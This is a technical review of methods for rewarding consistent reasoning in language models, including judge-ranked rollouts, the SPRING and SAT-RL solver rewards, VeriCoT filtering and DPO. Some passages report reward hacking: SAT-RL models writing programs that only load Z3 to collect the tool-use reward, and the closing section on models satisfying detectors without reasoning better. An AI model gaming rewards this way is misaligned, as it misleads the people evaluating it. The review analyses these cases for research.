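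For each question, the model samples eight rollouts, and a program gives the wrong ones a reward of 0. A judge model, OpenAI's open gpt-oss-20b, then reads all the correct rollouts together and ranks them, with ties allowed. Its instructions cover contradictions, leaps in logic, missing justification and calculation mistakes, so the ranking reflects more than consistency. The judge sees the question and the reference answer but not the image.

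A program converts the ranks into scores. If K rollouts are correct, each gets

s = (number of correct rollouts ranked below it + ½ × number tied with it) / (K − 1)

The average of these scores is always 0.5. Subtracting that average and adding the 1 point for a correct answer gives the final reward:

R = 1 + (s − 0.5)

Correct rollouts therefore earn between 0.5 and 1.5, and even the worst earns more than a wrong one. If only one rollout is correct, there is nothing to compare it with, so it earns 1.

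Suppose four of the eight rollouts, A to D, are correct. The judge ranks A first, B and C tied for second, and D last, perhaps because D contradicts itself.

| Rollout | Score s | Reward | Advantage | Outcome-only advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 1.5 | +1.79 | +1 |
| B and C | 0.5 | 1 | +0.89 | +1 |
| D | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | +1 |
| Four wrong rollouts | none | 0 | −0.89 | −1 |

Here training leaves D alone, and if more than half of the rollouts were correct, training would discourage it.

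But the reward is purely relative, so a rollout that contradicts itself still earns the full point if it is the only correct one. Several contradictory rollouts can also earn the full point if the judge ranks them equally. This is most likely on hard questions, where few rollouts are correct. On easy questions, a sound chain can lose reward because the others are better. The judge's instructions reduce this problem by requiring ties between equally good chains.

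The exact formula seems to matter little. Three other ways of turning ranks into rewards gave results within 1.5 points of this one.

### Scoring each rollout alone

For comparison, the Notre Dame team trained two models with rewards that score each rollout separately. One used a process reward model that marks every step as right or wrong and averages the marks. The other used gpt-oss-20b again, this time to score the quality of each rollout's reasoning between 0 and 1. Scoring rollouts this way takes eight calls to the judge per question, while ranking takes one, and the judge may apply a slightly different standard on each call.

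To test this, the team scored the same rollouts four times with each method. The ranking rewards varied less, with an average variance of 0.016 compared with 0.026. Part of that difference may have nothing to do with how stable the judge is, because the ranking method always gives wrong rollouts 0, which lowers its average variance if the average includes them.

The two methods also differ in how they treat wrong answers. According to the published formulas, the individual score is added to the correctness reward whether or not the answer is right. A wrong answer with well-written reasoning could receive 0.9, almost as much as a correct answer with worthless reasoning (1). Ranking gives every wrong answer 0. Any advantage of ranking could therefore come partly from this rule rather than from the side-by-side comparison. Testing an individual score that counted only for correct answers would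 separate the two explanations, but the paper doesn't report such a run.

### Reliability-conditioned accuracy

The main results use a measure called reliability-conditioned accuracy, which counts an answer only if it is correct and the reasoning supports it:

Reliability-conditioned accuracy = accuracy − share of outputs that are correct but inconsistent

Both terms are percentages of all outputs. The table gives averages over five benchmarks, with 500 questions from each.

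| Training | Accuracy | Correct but inconsistent | Reliability-conditioned accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (original model) | 49.0% | 1.7% | 47.3% |
| Outcome-only | 53.6% | 6.2% | 47.4% |
| With process reward model | 49.1% | 2.3% | 46.8% |
| With individual scores | 53.8% | 1.5% | 52.3% |
| With groupwise ranking | 55.9% | 1.2% | 54.7% |

By this measure, outcome-only training barely helped, because more correct answers with inconsistent reasoning offset nearly all of its gain in correct answers. Groupwise ranking raised the figure from 47.4% to 54.7%. Of the 7.3-point gain, 5 points came from fewer inconsistencies and 2.3 from higher accuracy. Its lead over individual scores came almost entirely from accuracy, since both methods made inconsistent correct answers rare.

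The process reward model kept inconsistency low but lost nearly all of the accuracy gain. The Notre Dame team thinks this happened because the model in training came to write chains unlike those the process reward model had learned to score. CORA's frozen classifier faces the same risk.

The 7.3-point gain depends partly on when training stopped. During outcome-only training, inconsistency grew, and the model's reliability-conditioned accuracy peaked at about 51.2% after 20 to 30 steps, then fell to 47.4% at step 140. Groupwise ranking scored only about 3.5 points above that peak. The paper's appendix also describes what appears to be another outcome-only run on the same data, which ended at 49.9%. Differences of 2 or 3 points between methods could therefore be partly chance.

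The evaluation also used a judge model to decide which outputs were inconsistent, but the paper doesn't name it. If it was gpt-oss-20b, the same model supplied both the reward and the measurement. The Notre Dame team reviewed the judge's verdicts by hand and found two recurring errors. When the options' contents appeared only in the image, the judge sometimes couldn't match the object in the reasoning to the letter in the answer. It also flagged some chains that had proposed one answer and later switched to another with little explanation. The team gives no rate for either error. Both inflate the inconsistency rate, but they would affect the comparison between methods only if they were more common for some models than for others.

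Accuracy, which doesn't depend on that judge, was 44.71% on the 510 open-ended questions with both outcome-only training and groupwise ranking. The share of correct but inconsistent outputs was 3.14% with outcome-only training and 0.39% with ranking, so ranking changed how the model argued for its answers.

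## A logic solver that checks every step: SPRING

R1-Reward, CORA and the groupwise ranking reward all rely on a learned model to decide whether reasoning is sound, and learned models make mistakes. For logic puzzles, a program can check the reasoning exactly if the puzzle and the reasoning are written as formulas. Ali, Wang and colleagues (2026) use this approach in SPRING, the training system they present in *Rewarding Novel Deductions*. The language model writes its reasoning in both words and logic, and a solver checks every logical statement during reinforcement learning.

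### What a satisfiability solver does

A satisfiability solver takes a set of formulas and searches for values that make them all true. If it finds such values, the set is satisfiable. If it proves that none exist, the formulas contradict each other and the set is unsatisfiable. SAT solvers work with variables that are either true or false, while solvers for satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) also handle numbers and other kinds of data. SPRING uses Z3, an SMT solver from Microsoft.

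The beginner's tutorial *Satisfiability Modulo Theories* (Barrett, Tinelli and colleagues, 2025) gives an example about ages. In 10 years, Alice will be twice as old as Bob is now, and in 22 years, Bob will be twice as old as Alice is now. The solver returns 18 for Alice and 14 for Bob. If the user adds that Alice is younger than Bob, the three statements together become unsatisfiable, even though no two of them conflict.

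A solver can also test whether a conclusion follows from premises. The user adds the negation of the conclusion to the premises and checks whether the set is still satisfiable. "All humans are mortal", "Socrates is human" and "Socrates is not mortal" cannot all be true, so the first two imply that Socrates is mortal. Microsoft's *Propositional Logic*, a page of the Z3 guide, states the general rule that a formula is true in every case exactly when its negation is unsatisfiable.

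### What the model has to write

For each puzzle, the model writes parsed premises, a list of reasoning steps and a final solution. In ZebraLogic, one of the three benchmarks, the model must work out which person, pet, drink and so on belongs in each numbered house. Each name stands for a house number, so the clue that the cat is immediately to the left of the coffee becomes "cat + 1 == coffee".

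The reasoning steps alternate between words and logic. The model might write that the engineer lives in house 2, so the dog does not, and then add the formal step "dog != 2". The solver checks only the formal steps, so a sentence could be nonsense, or contradict the formula next to it, without changing the solver's result.

Ali and colleagues describe no SFT stage, so SPRING is not a hybrid of supervised and reinforcement learning in the way that R1-Reward is. Reinforcement learning starts from publicly released models, which get the output format from a long prompt and two small reward terms.

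### Valid, tautological, novel and contradictory steps

The solver starts with two sets of formulas. The domain rules hold for every puzzle of a given type (each house has exactly one pet, for example), and the premises are the model's translation of the clues. The solver then checks each formal step against four definitions:

- A step is **valid** if it is compatible with the rules and premises, and its negation is not.
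- A step is **tautological** if the domain rules alone imply it.
- A step is **novel** if it is valid, is not tautological, is not equivalent to a premise, and does not follow from the domain rules and the earlier accepted steps.
- A step is **contradictory** if it cannot be true together with the rules, the premises and the earlier accepted steps.

The novelty test leaves out the premises because they imply every valid step. If the test included them, nothing could be novel.

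A short puzzle shows how this works. Knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. A says, "B is a knave." B says, "We are both knaves." B can't be a knight, because a knight could not truthfully say this. So B is a knave and the statement is false, which makes A a knight. Suppose the model writes these four formal steps in order:

| Formal step | Compatible with the premises? | Already implied by earlier steps? | Verdict |
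| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| B is a knave | Yes | No | Valid and novel |
| A is a knight | Yes | No | Valid and novel |
| B is a knave (again) | Yes | Yes | Valid, not novel |
| B is a knight | No | No | Contradictory |

"A is a knight" counts as novel even though it follows directly from "B is a knave" and A's statement, because the novelty test ignores A's statement. "B is a knight or a knave" would be tautological.

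The definition also gives the same conclusion different credit depending on how the model divides it into steps. B's statement is possible only if A is a knight and B is a knave, so the premise that encodes it is logically equivalent to the complete solution. A model that wrote "A is a knight and B is a knave" as one step would therefore get no credit for novelty, but it would get credit twice if it split the conclusion into two steps.

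If a puzzle's premises allow only one solution, every formal statement about the puzzle is either valid (true in that solution) or contradictory (false in it). A case study of four ZebraLogic puzzles fits this, since the number of contradictions in every trace equals the number of parsed steps that are not valid. So on these puzzles the contradiction penalty applies to any false step, even if it conflicts with nothing the model wrote earlier.

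It also means that a correct guess counts as valid, because the solver checks whether a step follows from the premises, not whether the model's earlier steps lead to it. A model that already knew the answer could list the contents of the houses in any order, with no argument, and still earn credit for valid and novel steps.

### Suppositions

People often solve such puzzles by contradiction. Suppose B is a knight. Then B's statement is true, so B is a knave, which is impossible. But if the model writes "B is a knight" as a formal step, the solver classes it as contradictory, as if the model had asserted it, because the step format has no marker for a temporary assumption. Z3 itself could handle one. Slides from FLOLAC, a summer school on logic, describe a "push" command that opens a new scope and a "pop" command that removes everything added since, but SPRING's format gives the model no way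 to use them.

SPRING does not add a contradictory step to the accepted steps, so the step doesn't affect the verdicts on later ones. However, SPRING also checks whether all the formal steps in the output are compatible with the final solution. If the code follows the published definition of this check, a single formal supposition that conflicts with the solution, such as "B is a knight" when the solution makes B a knave, causes the output to fail the whole check and also incurs the contradiction penalty. The same would happen if the model later withdrew the step.

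The ZebraLogic prompt limits formal steps to those that follow from the clues and earlier steps, which rules out bare suppositions. The model can still suppose something in words, or write a conditional with the permitted operators. For example, "not a knight, or a knave" means the same as "if a knight, then a knave". For the grouping questions in AR-LSAT, a benchmark of analytical reasoning questions from a law school admission test, the prompt adds an explicit "if … then" operator and lets the model mark an answer option as impossible.

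Ali and colleagues print no prompt for knights and knaves, where suppositions are most useful. Their worked example opens by supposing that A is a knight and describes the deduction that B is a knave as valid under that assumption. B is a knight in the puzzle's solution, so the deduction would be valid only as a conditional and would be contradictory if the model wrote it as an ordinary formal step.

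These rules probably encourage the model to explore in prose and write only settled conclusions in logic. A formal trace without contradictions may therefore leave out most of the search that produced it.

### The reward

If the premises are unsatisfiable or do not determine a unique answer, the model earns only a base reward. Otherwise, it also earns a process reward:

R = base + (0.5 + 0.5 × accuracy) × process

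base = 0.15 × parsed + 0.10 × format + 0.60 × accuracy

process = 0.40 × novelty + 0.30 × consistency − 0.15 × contradiction

"Parsed" and "format" are each 1 or 0. Accuracy on ZebraLogic is also 1 or 0, because the whole grid has to be right. Ali and colleagues give no range for the three process terms, nor a formula for turning verdicts on individual steps into a score. If these terms also run from 0 to 1, rollouts in the right format earn the following:

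| Rollout | Novelty | Consistency | Contradiction | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct and fully coherent | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.55 |
| Correct, but no novel steps | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.15 |
| Correct, with contradictory steps that clash with the answer | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.70 |
| Wrong, with the best possible process score | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Wrong, with contradictory steps that match the answer | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.325 |
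| Wrong, with contradictory steps that clash with the answer | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.175 |

On this scale, contradictions lower the reward by at most 0.15, or 0.075 when the answer is wrong. This penalty is the smallest part of the process reward, but it could be much larger if the contradiction term were a raw count.

The consistency check leaves out the premises, so a wrong answer can still benefit from contradictory steps that match it. The check requires only that the steps and the solution can be true together under the domain rules. This is weaker than CORA's standard, which requires the reasoning to entail the answer. In the puzzle above, the single step "B is a knave" is compatible with the correct solution and with the wrong solution that both are knaves.

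R1-Reward gives wrong answers no consistency credit, whereas SPRING gives them half. But if every answer in a GRPO group is wrong, normalizing the rewards cancels the halving, and differences in process alone can determine the update. Part of SPRING's benefit may therefore come from puzzles the model can't yet solve, where outcome-only rewards provide almost no training signal.

### Four models and three benchmarks

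Ali and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, Qwen3-8B and Phi-4-Reasoning with GRPO, using groups of eight rollouts. For training, they used 250 ZebraLogic puzzles, 900 AR-LSAT questions and 300 knights-and-knaves puzzles with two to eight characters. The test sets contained 700, 230 and 700 items, respectively.

For comparison, they trained each model with a reward of 0.15 × parsed + 0.60 × accuracy, once with an ordinary prompt and once with SPRING's mixture of words and logic. Each cell in the table shows the accuracy of the better of these two outcome-only versions, then of SPRING without its novelty reward, then of SPRING with the full reward.

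| Model | ZebraLogic | AR-LSAT | Knights and knaves |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 38.6% / 19.3% / 54.0% | 35.7% / 42.6% / 47.0% | 73.6% / 78.6% / 85.3% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 67.3% / 61.4% / 73.7% | 66.5% / 67.4% / 72.2% | 76.6% / 82.9% / 88.7% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 49.0% / 53.7% / 55.7% | 29.1% / 27.4% / 34.3% | 81.4% / 83.6% / 89.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.9% / 69.4% / 77.9% | 67.3% / 56.5% / 73.9% | 77.1% / 87.1% / 93.1% |

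The full reward came first in all 12 comparisons and beat outcome-only training by 5 to 16 points, a more consistent accuracy gain than CORA's. The larger improvements that the paper reports over untrained models need more careful interpretation. On AR-LSAT, SPRING raised Qwen3-4B-Thinking from 7.7% to 72.2%, but outcome-only training with the same prompt reached 66.5%. Ali and colleagues also compare SPRING with Logic-LM, an older method in which a model translates the problem and a solver finds the answer. Logic-LM scored between 4% and 9% on knights and knaves, about the same as random guessing, so beating it there is weak evidence for SPRING.

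The middle figures, for SPRING without the novelty reward, matter most for inconsistency rewards because this version still rewards consistency with the solution and penalizes contradictions. It beat outcome-only training in 7 of the 12 cases, including all four on knights and knaves, and lost in the other five. With Qwen3-1.7B on ZebraLogic, it even did worse than the untrained model, which solved 31.9% of the puzzles with the same prompt. It got almost the same share of cells right as the full-reward version (59.6% against 59.9%), but completed far fewer grids.

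*Logic-Verified GRPO*, which also uses Z3 to reward individual steps, gives weaker reason to expect a gain in accuracy. It reports that both GRPO variants it tested improved accuracy by 8 to 10 points over the baseline. The main advantage it reports for step checking is better calibration, meaning that the model's confidence matches its accuracy more closely.

### Removing parts of the reward

Ali and colleagues looked more closely at Qwen3-4B-Thinking on ZebraLogic, where they also trained a version with neither the novelty reward nor the contradiction penalty:

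| Reward | Accuracy | Steps, solved puzzles | Steps, failed puzzles | Formal steps that parsed, failed puzzles | Contradictions per 100 steps, failed puzzles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full | 73.71% | 22.4 | 9.4 | 99% | 0.46 |
| No novelty reward | 61.42% | 35.2 | 49.1 | 76% | 6.77 |
| No novelty reward or contradiction penalty | 66.14% | 34.8 | 11.2 | 61% | 2.52 |

Of the two models trained without the novelty reward, the one trained with the contradiction penalty was 4.7 points less accurate. It also contradicted itself or the premises more than twice as often in its failed traces.

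Parsing failures explain some of this difference, because the solver can't find contradictions in steps it can't parse. Without the penalty, 39% of formal steps failed to parse. But of the steps that did parse, 91% were valid without the penalty, compared with 82% with it. Ali and colleagues suggest that a penalty discourages bad steps without guiding the model towards useful ones, so it helps only alongside a reward for progress.

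That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it, because no version keeps the novelty reward and removes only the penalty. The penalty might improve the full system, harm it slightly or make no difference. Adding the novelty reward to a system that already had the penalty raised accuracy by 12.3 points, so there is much stronger evidence that the novelty reward contributed to the gain.

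The 66.14% accuracy in the last row is the same as that of the outcome-only version with the same prompt, although the paper defines different rewards for the two versions. If both figures came from the same runs, the last row would lack the consistency reward too, and the comparison would no longer isolate the effect of the penalty.

Ali and colleagues also describe their results as averages over three runs. But all 16 puzzle accuracies for SPRING and its novelty-free version, on the two test sets of 700 puzzles, correspond to whole numbers of solved puzzles. Any one average of three runs would do so only about a third of the time. The figures may therefore come from single runs, which would make a gap of 4.7 points less certain.

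It is also unclear whether the novelty reward made the reasoning more novel, because Ali and colleagues report the number of novel steps only for the model trained with the full reward. That model wrote an average of about 3.6 novel steps per puzzle. Its outputs averaged about 19 steps, half of them formal, so more than half of its formal steps added nothing new by SPRING's definition. The shorter traces suggest less padding, though a model could also shorten its traces by leaving out deductions it needed.

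The contradiction rates are also hard to compare because each version's failed traces come from a different set of puzzles. With the full reward, 113 of the 184 failures were on the largest puzzles, where the model wrote only about two novel steps on average. A trace that stops after a few easy deductions gives the model few chances to make an error.

### The model writes the premises

Z3 doesn't share the biases of a judge model, and its verdicts on these small puzzles should be exact, but it checks steps against the premises as the model translated them. If the model misreads B's statement, "We are both knaves", as "At least one of us is a knave", the premises still have exactly one solution, but A becomes the knave and B the knight. The solver will then class "B is a knight" as valid and novel and "B is a knave" as contradictory, which is the reverse of the truth. A rollout that follows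 this reasoning to its wrong conclusion earns up to 0.60.

Requiring a unique solution catches some translation errors. For example, if the model mistranslated A's statement as "B is a knight", the premises would have no solution, and the rollout would lose its process reward.

Even the ZebraLogic prompt contains a questionable translation. It instructs the model to encode "There is one house between Eric and the bird keeper" as "Eric + 2 == bird_keeper". The clue does not specify who is on the left, but the formula puts Eric there. If the bird keeper is on the left and the other premises are correct, the formula excludes the puzzle's only solution. The premises are then unsatisfiable, and the model loses the process reward even though it followed the prompt.

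The solver that supplied the reward also measured the traces, again using the model's own premises. The high validity rates and low contradiction rates therefore show that the formal steps fit the model's reading of the puzzle, but that reading could still be wrong.

In the most common type of failure on ZebraLogic (84 of 184), the output counted as "solver-consistent" although the solution was wrong. In the example given, two houses have the same style and the same flowers, which the domain rules forbid. The label therefore seems to mean only that the premises were satisfiable, not that the solution passed every check.

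Ali and colleagues also don't test faithfulness. They never alter a formal step to see whether the final solution changes. They don't specify whether Qwen3-4B-Thinking and Phi-4-Reasoning, the two models built to reason at length before answering, did so before writing the checked steps. If the models did, those steps may be a tidy account of a solution they had already found.

### Checking the translation: SAT-RL

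*SAT-RL* (Sun and Meel, 2026) avoids the problem of unchecked premises by comparing the model's formula with a reference. It also uses the solver differently. The model translates a puzzle into a short program, the solver runs it, and the model uses the result to answer. Training therefore checks the translation but doesn't reward consistency in the written reasoning.

Training begins with SFT on 1,260 synthetic examples that include working solver programs. Reinforcement learning then uses yes-or-no puzzles that another research group generated from known formulas. The reward has four parts:

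R = format + correctness + tool use + equivalence

Format and tool use are worth 0.1 each. Correctness is 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and slightly below −1 for a wrong answer, so random guessing loses points on average. Equivalence is 1 if the model's formula has the same meaning as the reference formula. Z3 tests this by searching for a case in which one formula is true and the other false, and if none exists, the formulas are equivalent.

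Sun and Meel trained Qwen3.5-9B in several versions, with three runs of each:

| Version | Accuracy | Formulas equivalent to the reference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full method | 97.2% | 94.0% |
| Without the equivalence reward | 91.2% | 80.6% |
| Without SFT | 54.9% | 48.1% |

Removing SFT had by far the largest effect and left accuracy close to random guessing. The original model rarely produced an answer in the required format, so the supervised stage probably helped partly by teaching it, as in REVEAL. SFT alone reached 70.0% accuracy, and reinforcement learning added the remaining 27 points.

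Without the equivalence reward, the model sometimes wrote programs that only loaded Z3 and printed a message saying so. These programs earned the reward for tool use without solving anything. The equivalence reward discourages this because such a program contains no formula to match.

Equivalence still doesn't guarantee a faithful translation. In a worked example from the paper, the model's program omits one of the puzzle's four conditions but earns the full reward, because the other three already imply it. If a puzzle's conditions contradict each other, every contradictory formula is equivalent to the reference. A model that correctly predicted the answer "no" could therefore earn the full point by writing any contradiction, without translating the puzzle.

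## Logic checks that select the training examples: VeriCoT

SPRING runs the Z3 solver during reinforcement learning, on puzzles that the model itself translates into logic. In *VeriCoT*, Feng, Weir and colleagues (2025) apply Z3 to reasoning in ordinary prose and use the results to choose examples before training, so the model being trained never has to write a formula.

### From sentences to formulas

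VeriCoT splits a chain into short steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, handles the language and Z3 handles the logic. Each step goes through the following checks:

1. Claude translates the step into a formula, reusing the vocabulary of earlier steps. If the vocabulary lacks a term, Claude adds it and tries again, up to three times. If this fails, the step is "untranslatable".
2. Z3 tests whether the statements collected so far rule the formula out. If they do, the step is a "contradiction".
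3. If those statements imply the formula, the step is "entailed".
4. Otherwise, Claude proposes premises from the question, a source document or common sense, and Z3 discards any that conflict with earlier statements. If the remaining premises make the formula follow, the step passes. If not, it is "ungrounded".

A chain passes only if every step passes. In one legal example, a document grants benefits to children under 21 who live with a parent, and the question is whether Charlie, born in 2005, qualifies in 2023.

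| Step in the chain | Premise that supports it | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob | The same facts | Question |
| Charlie is at most 18 in 2023 | A person's age is at most the current year minus the birth year | Common sense |
| A child who is 18 or younger and lives with a parent qualifies | A child under 21 who lives with a parent qualifies | Document |
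| Charlie qualifies in 2023 | None needed | Earlier steps |

If the second step had put Charlie's age at "at most 15", the step would be ungrounded by Feng and colleagues' own formulas, because "at most 15" and "at most 18" can both be true. They write that the checker would report a contradiction, but Z3 would also need a premise about Charlie's minimum age to find one. The label therefore depends on which premises Claude happens to write down.

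Most chains that pass do so only because Claude supplies premises. On the three test sets, 15.2% to 45.2% of chains passed when Claude supplied premises, and 0.6% to 3.3% passed when it didn't. Claude could also supply a false premise to make a step follow, so an optional judge model checks whether the document supports each premise taken from it and whether each common-sense premise is acceptable. The judge rejected 4% to 13% of the document premises and 7% to 16% of the common-sense ones.

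### A contradiction behind a right answer

One biomedical question is whether connexin hemichannels, which are pores in cell membranes, can be used to deliver drugs. The chain reaches the correct answer, yes. Its steps are that the pores let through molecules of up to 1,000 daltons (a unit of molecular mass) and that therapeutic macromolecules can therefore pass. Claude added the common-sense premise that these macromolecules weigh more than 1,000 daltons, and Z3 found the contradiction.

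VeriCoT may have helped create the conflict, though. The original conclusion mentions only "various types of therapeutic molecules", and VeriCoT added the word "macromolecules" when it split the chain into steps.

Feng and colleagues also had the model revise chains that failed, and the revised version of this one passed. But under its formulas, any macromolecule can still enter one type of connexin hemichannel, all macromolecules weigh more than 1,000 daltons, and nothing that heavy can enter any connexin hemichannel. These formulas are consistent only if no macromolecules exist. Z3 accepts them because the new chain doesn't include the claim that a macromolecule exists.

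### Supervised training on chains that pass

For the training experiments, Feng and colleagues had Claude write chains for BioASQ, a dataset of biomedical questions with research abstracts, and ProofWriter, a dataset of small sets of invented facts and rules. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on chains that passed both Z3 and the judge model, about 1,200 according to the 2026 conference version of *VeriCoT*. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same model on randomly chosen chains from Claude.

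| Training | BioASQ: accuracy | BioASQ: chains that pass | ProofWriter: accuracy | ProofWriter: chains that pass |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 77.4% | 22.8% | 47.5% | 21.8% |
| SFT on random chains | 78.5% | 22.9% | 47.3% | 24.6% |
| SFT on chains that passed | 79.7% | 22.9% | 51.1% | 23.2% |
| SFT on chains that passed, then preference training | 79.4% | 26.8% | 51.8% | 27.8% |

Training on chains that passed the logic check, rather than on random chains, raised accuracy by 1.2 points on BioASQ and 3.8 points on ProofWriter. That is about 4 more correct answers out of 340 and 15 more out of 400, so chance could explain the first gain and perhaps the second. The ProofWriter scores are also low, since every correct answer in the test set is "true" or "false" and guessing between them would score about 50%.

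More surprisingly, the filter did not raise the pass rate of the student's own reasoning, which was the same as with random chains on BioASQ and slightly lower on ProofWriter. SFT on logically checked examples seems to have improved the answers a little without improving the reasoning, at least as VeriCoT measures it.

Feng and colleagues attribute the accuracy gain to the filtered examples containing more correct answers, which fits the results. On ProofWriter's test questions, 94.1% of Claude's passing chains had the right answer, compared with 75.8% of all its chains. On BioASQ, where the training gain was smaller, the figures were 84.3% and 81.4%. But if this is the whole explanation, keeping every chain with a correct answer might work just as well. The paper doesn't report that comparison. VeriCoT would still have an advantage where no reference answers exist.

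### Learning from pairs

The last row of the table adds direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of outputs for the same question, one preferred and one rejected. Feng and colleagues took questions whose first chain had passed, sampled new chains, and kept those that failed. This gave them about 900 pairs, each with one passing and one failing chain.

Ganguly, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sequent-Prover*, use DPO to train models that write programs for Z3, and they define the loss as follows:

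L = −average of log σ(β × [d(y⁺) − d(y⁻)])

d(y) = log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x)

Here x is the question, y⁺ the preferred output and y⁻ the rejected one. π is the probability that the model in training assigns to an output, and π_ref is the probability that a frozen copy from the end of SFT assigns to it, so d(y) measures how much more likely the output has become since SFT. The function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls the strength of the preference. The loss falls when the preferred output gains probability relative to the rejected one.

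At the start, both values of d are zero and the loss is 0.69. With β = 0.1, the loss falls to 0.63 if the preferred chain becomes twice as likely and the rejected one half as likely. The loss depends only on the difference between the two values of d, so it also falls, to 0.66, if the preferred chain becomes half as likely and the rejected one a quarter as likely.

In reinforcement learning with an inconsistency reward, the detector scores fresh rollouts throughout training, whereas with DPO the checker labels a fixed set of chains beforehand. Labeling beforehand takes much less computation for VeriCoT, which needs Claude to process every step. It also leaves less room for reward gaming, because the model gets no feedback from the checker on new outputs. But DPO can't penalize new kinds of error that appear during training, and each pair records only which chain passed, not how badly the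 other failed.

How much this hurts DPO probably depends on where the pairs come from. *Aletheia* (2026), a study of models that verify code, reports that DPO rivalled fully online GRPO at larger model sizes. Its pairs came from 100 sampled outputs per prompt, chosen to resemble what the model would write during online training. Feng and colleagues don't specify which model wrote their resampled chains.

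In the VeriCoT experiment, DPO raised the rate at which the model's reasoning passed the checker by 3.9 points on BioASQ and 4.6 on ProofWriter. Accuracy hardly changed, with about one fewer correct answer on BioASQ and three more on ProofWriter.

The conference version also includes a small test of reinforcement learning with DAPO, the variant of GRPO that REVEAL used. With a reward for correct answers alone, Qwen reached 58.5% accuracy on ProofWriter, well above SFT and DPO, and its pass rate of 27.8% equalled theirs even though its training used no logic check. Adding VeriCoT's verdict to the reward raised accuracy by another 1.0 point and the pass rate by 2.4 points. On BioASQ, adding the verdict raised accuracy by 1.4 points and the pass rate by 1.8, but accuracy only returned to roughly the untrained model's level. According to the table, these runs lasted just four steps, so the results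 are at most weak evidence.

### What the filter selects for

A filter changes which questions the model trains on, as well as which reasoning chains, because the hardest questions mostly drop out. Ganguly and colleagues give the probability of getting at least one acceptable chain from K attempts as 1 − (1 − Z)^K, where Z is the chance that a single attempt passes. With four attempts, a question with Z = 50% yields a training example 94% of the time, while one with Z = 5% does so only 19% of the time.

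*Aryabhata* (2025), a model for the mathematics section of an Indian entrance exam, shows the size of this effect even with a simple filter for correct answers. Its developers sampled four chains per question and kept the correct ones. About 100,000 questions yielded examples for SFT. Another 31,470 had no correct chain, so the developers used them only in reinforcement learning.

VeriCoT is stricter, because a single bad step fails the whole chain. If each step independently had a 90% chance of passing, a four-step chain would pass 66% of the time and a ten-step chain only 35%. The chains that pass may therefore be shorter than the random chains and come from easier questions. Comparing passing and random chains for the same questions would remove much of this difference. Each DPO pair does use two chains for the same question, but the pairs include only questions on which a chain had already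 passed.

The filter also rejects many reasoning chains that contain no contradiction. On BioASQ, about three quarters of Claude's correct answers had chains that failed, and across the test sets the most common fault was an ungrounded step. One chain about tax law failed because Claude could not translate "there might be jurisdictional implications" into logic, and Claude fixed it by deleting the step. Hedges like this are often good reasoning, and a student model trained only on chains that pass would see fewer of them.

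Claude wrote the example chains, translated them and proposed their premises, so the same blind spots can affect both the examples and the check. The judge model adds its own preferences, and no training run separates its effect from Z3's. VeriCoT also measured the final pass rates, so any gain after DPO may come from sounder reasoning or just from sentences that are easier for Claude to translate and support. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot guarantee that the premises or the original prose are correct.

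Ganguly and colleagues try to keep empty formalizations from passing their filter. They label a teacher's output "gold" if the answer is correct and the Z3 program runs, represents the input and isn't trivial. Outputs with a correct answer but weak formal support are "silver", and the rest are "rejected". SFT uses only gold outputs, while DPO contrasts them with both other kinds, so the model also learns to avoid correct answers with weak support. A 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 85.6% to 96.0% after SFT and to 97.0% after DPO. A 27-billion-parameter model started at 99.1%, dropped 0.2 points after SFT and then rose to 99.5% after DPO.

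Like SPRING, VeriCoT does not test whether the answer depended on the reasoning. Pramanik, Maliha and colleagues address part of this problem in *NSF-CoT*. Their method translates each step into logic and also estimates which facts in the context the model relied on when it wrote the step.

### Repairing a chain from both sides

*Imbuing Large Language Models with Bidirectional Logic for Robust Chain Repair* (Cheng, Dai and colleagues, 2026) also uses SFT followed by DPO, but trains a model to repair broken chains. The model receives the question, a verified step before the error and a verified step after it, then writes the steps between them. The later verified step comes before the gap in the input, so the model can use it when writing the missing steps.

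They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-72B on about 780,000 examples made by removing steps from mathematics solutions and formal proofs. SFT alone could still produce empty repairs, such as a restatement of the earlier step. They therefore sampled four repairs per example and checked them with Python or with Lean 4, a program that verifies formal proofs. This produced about 312,000 DPO pairs. (The printed loss lacks the minus sign, which would reverse the preference and is presumably a misprint.) The rejected repairs fell into four groups:

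| Kind of rejected repair | Share |
| --- | --- |
| Missing a necessary step | 41% |
| Right structure, but a wrong constant, operator or similar detail | 27% |
| Code or proof that does not compile or run | 18% |
| Symbols that the problem never defined | 14% |

Contradiction is not a separate group, and Python can test an equation far more easily than detect a missing argument. It is therefore unclear how the largest group was identified for the ordinary mathematics problems.

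Cheng and colleagues rejected judge models because of their "known sycophancy and structural blindness" in assessing formal logic, expecting them to approve repairs that merely sound right. To test this, they had GPT-4o choose the preferred repairs for preference training instead. On the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark, accuracy fell from 53.7% to 46.2%, below the 49.8% that the model reached with SFT alone. Preference training with this judge also did worse than SFT alone on code repair and formal proofs.

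GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a stronger judge might do better. Small differences in the paper should also be read with caution, because its text reports a 2.6-point gain from DPO at the tightest token limit, where its table shows no change. But the 7.5-point drop is large, and DPO with the symbolic checker raised accuracy on all three benchmarks by 3 to 6 points. VeriCoT's DPO stage produced no such gain. It had far fewer pairs, and its solver checked Claude's translation of the reasoning, whereas Lean checks the proof the model wrote.

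## How models earned the reward without reasoning better: FaithRL and the Apple study

VeriCoT's checker judged a fixed set of chains before training, so the student model had little opportunity to exploit it. When a detector scores new rollouts throughout training, the model can happen to produce outputs that satisfy the detector without reasoning better, and training then reinforces them. Two studies from 2026 observed this and gave examples. In both, the outputs had the property that the reward measured, so a more accurate detector would not have helped.

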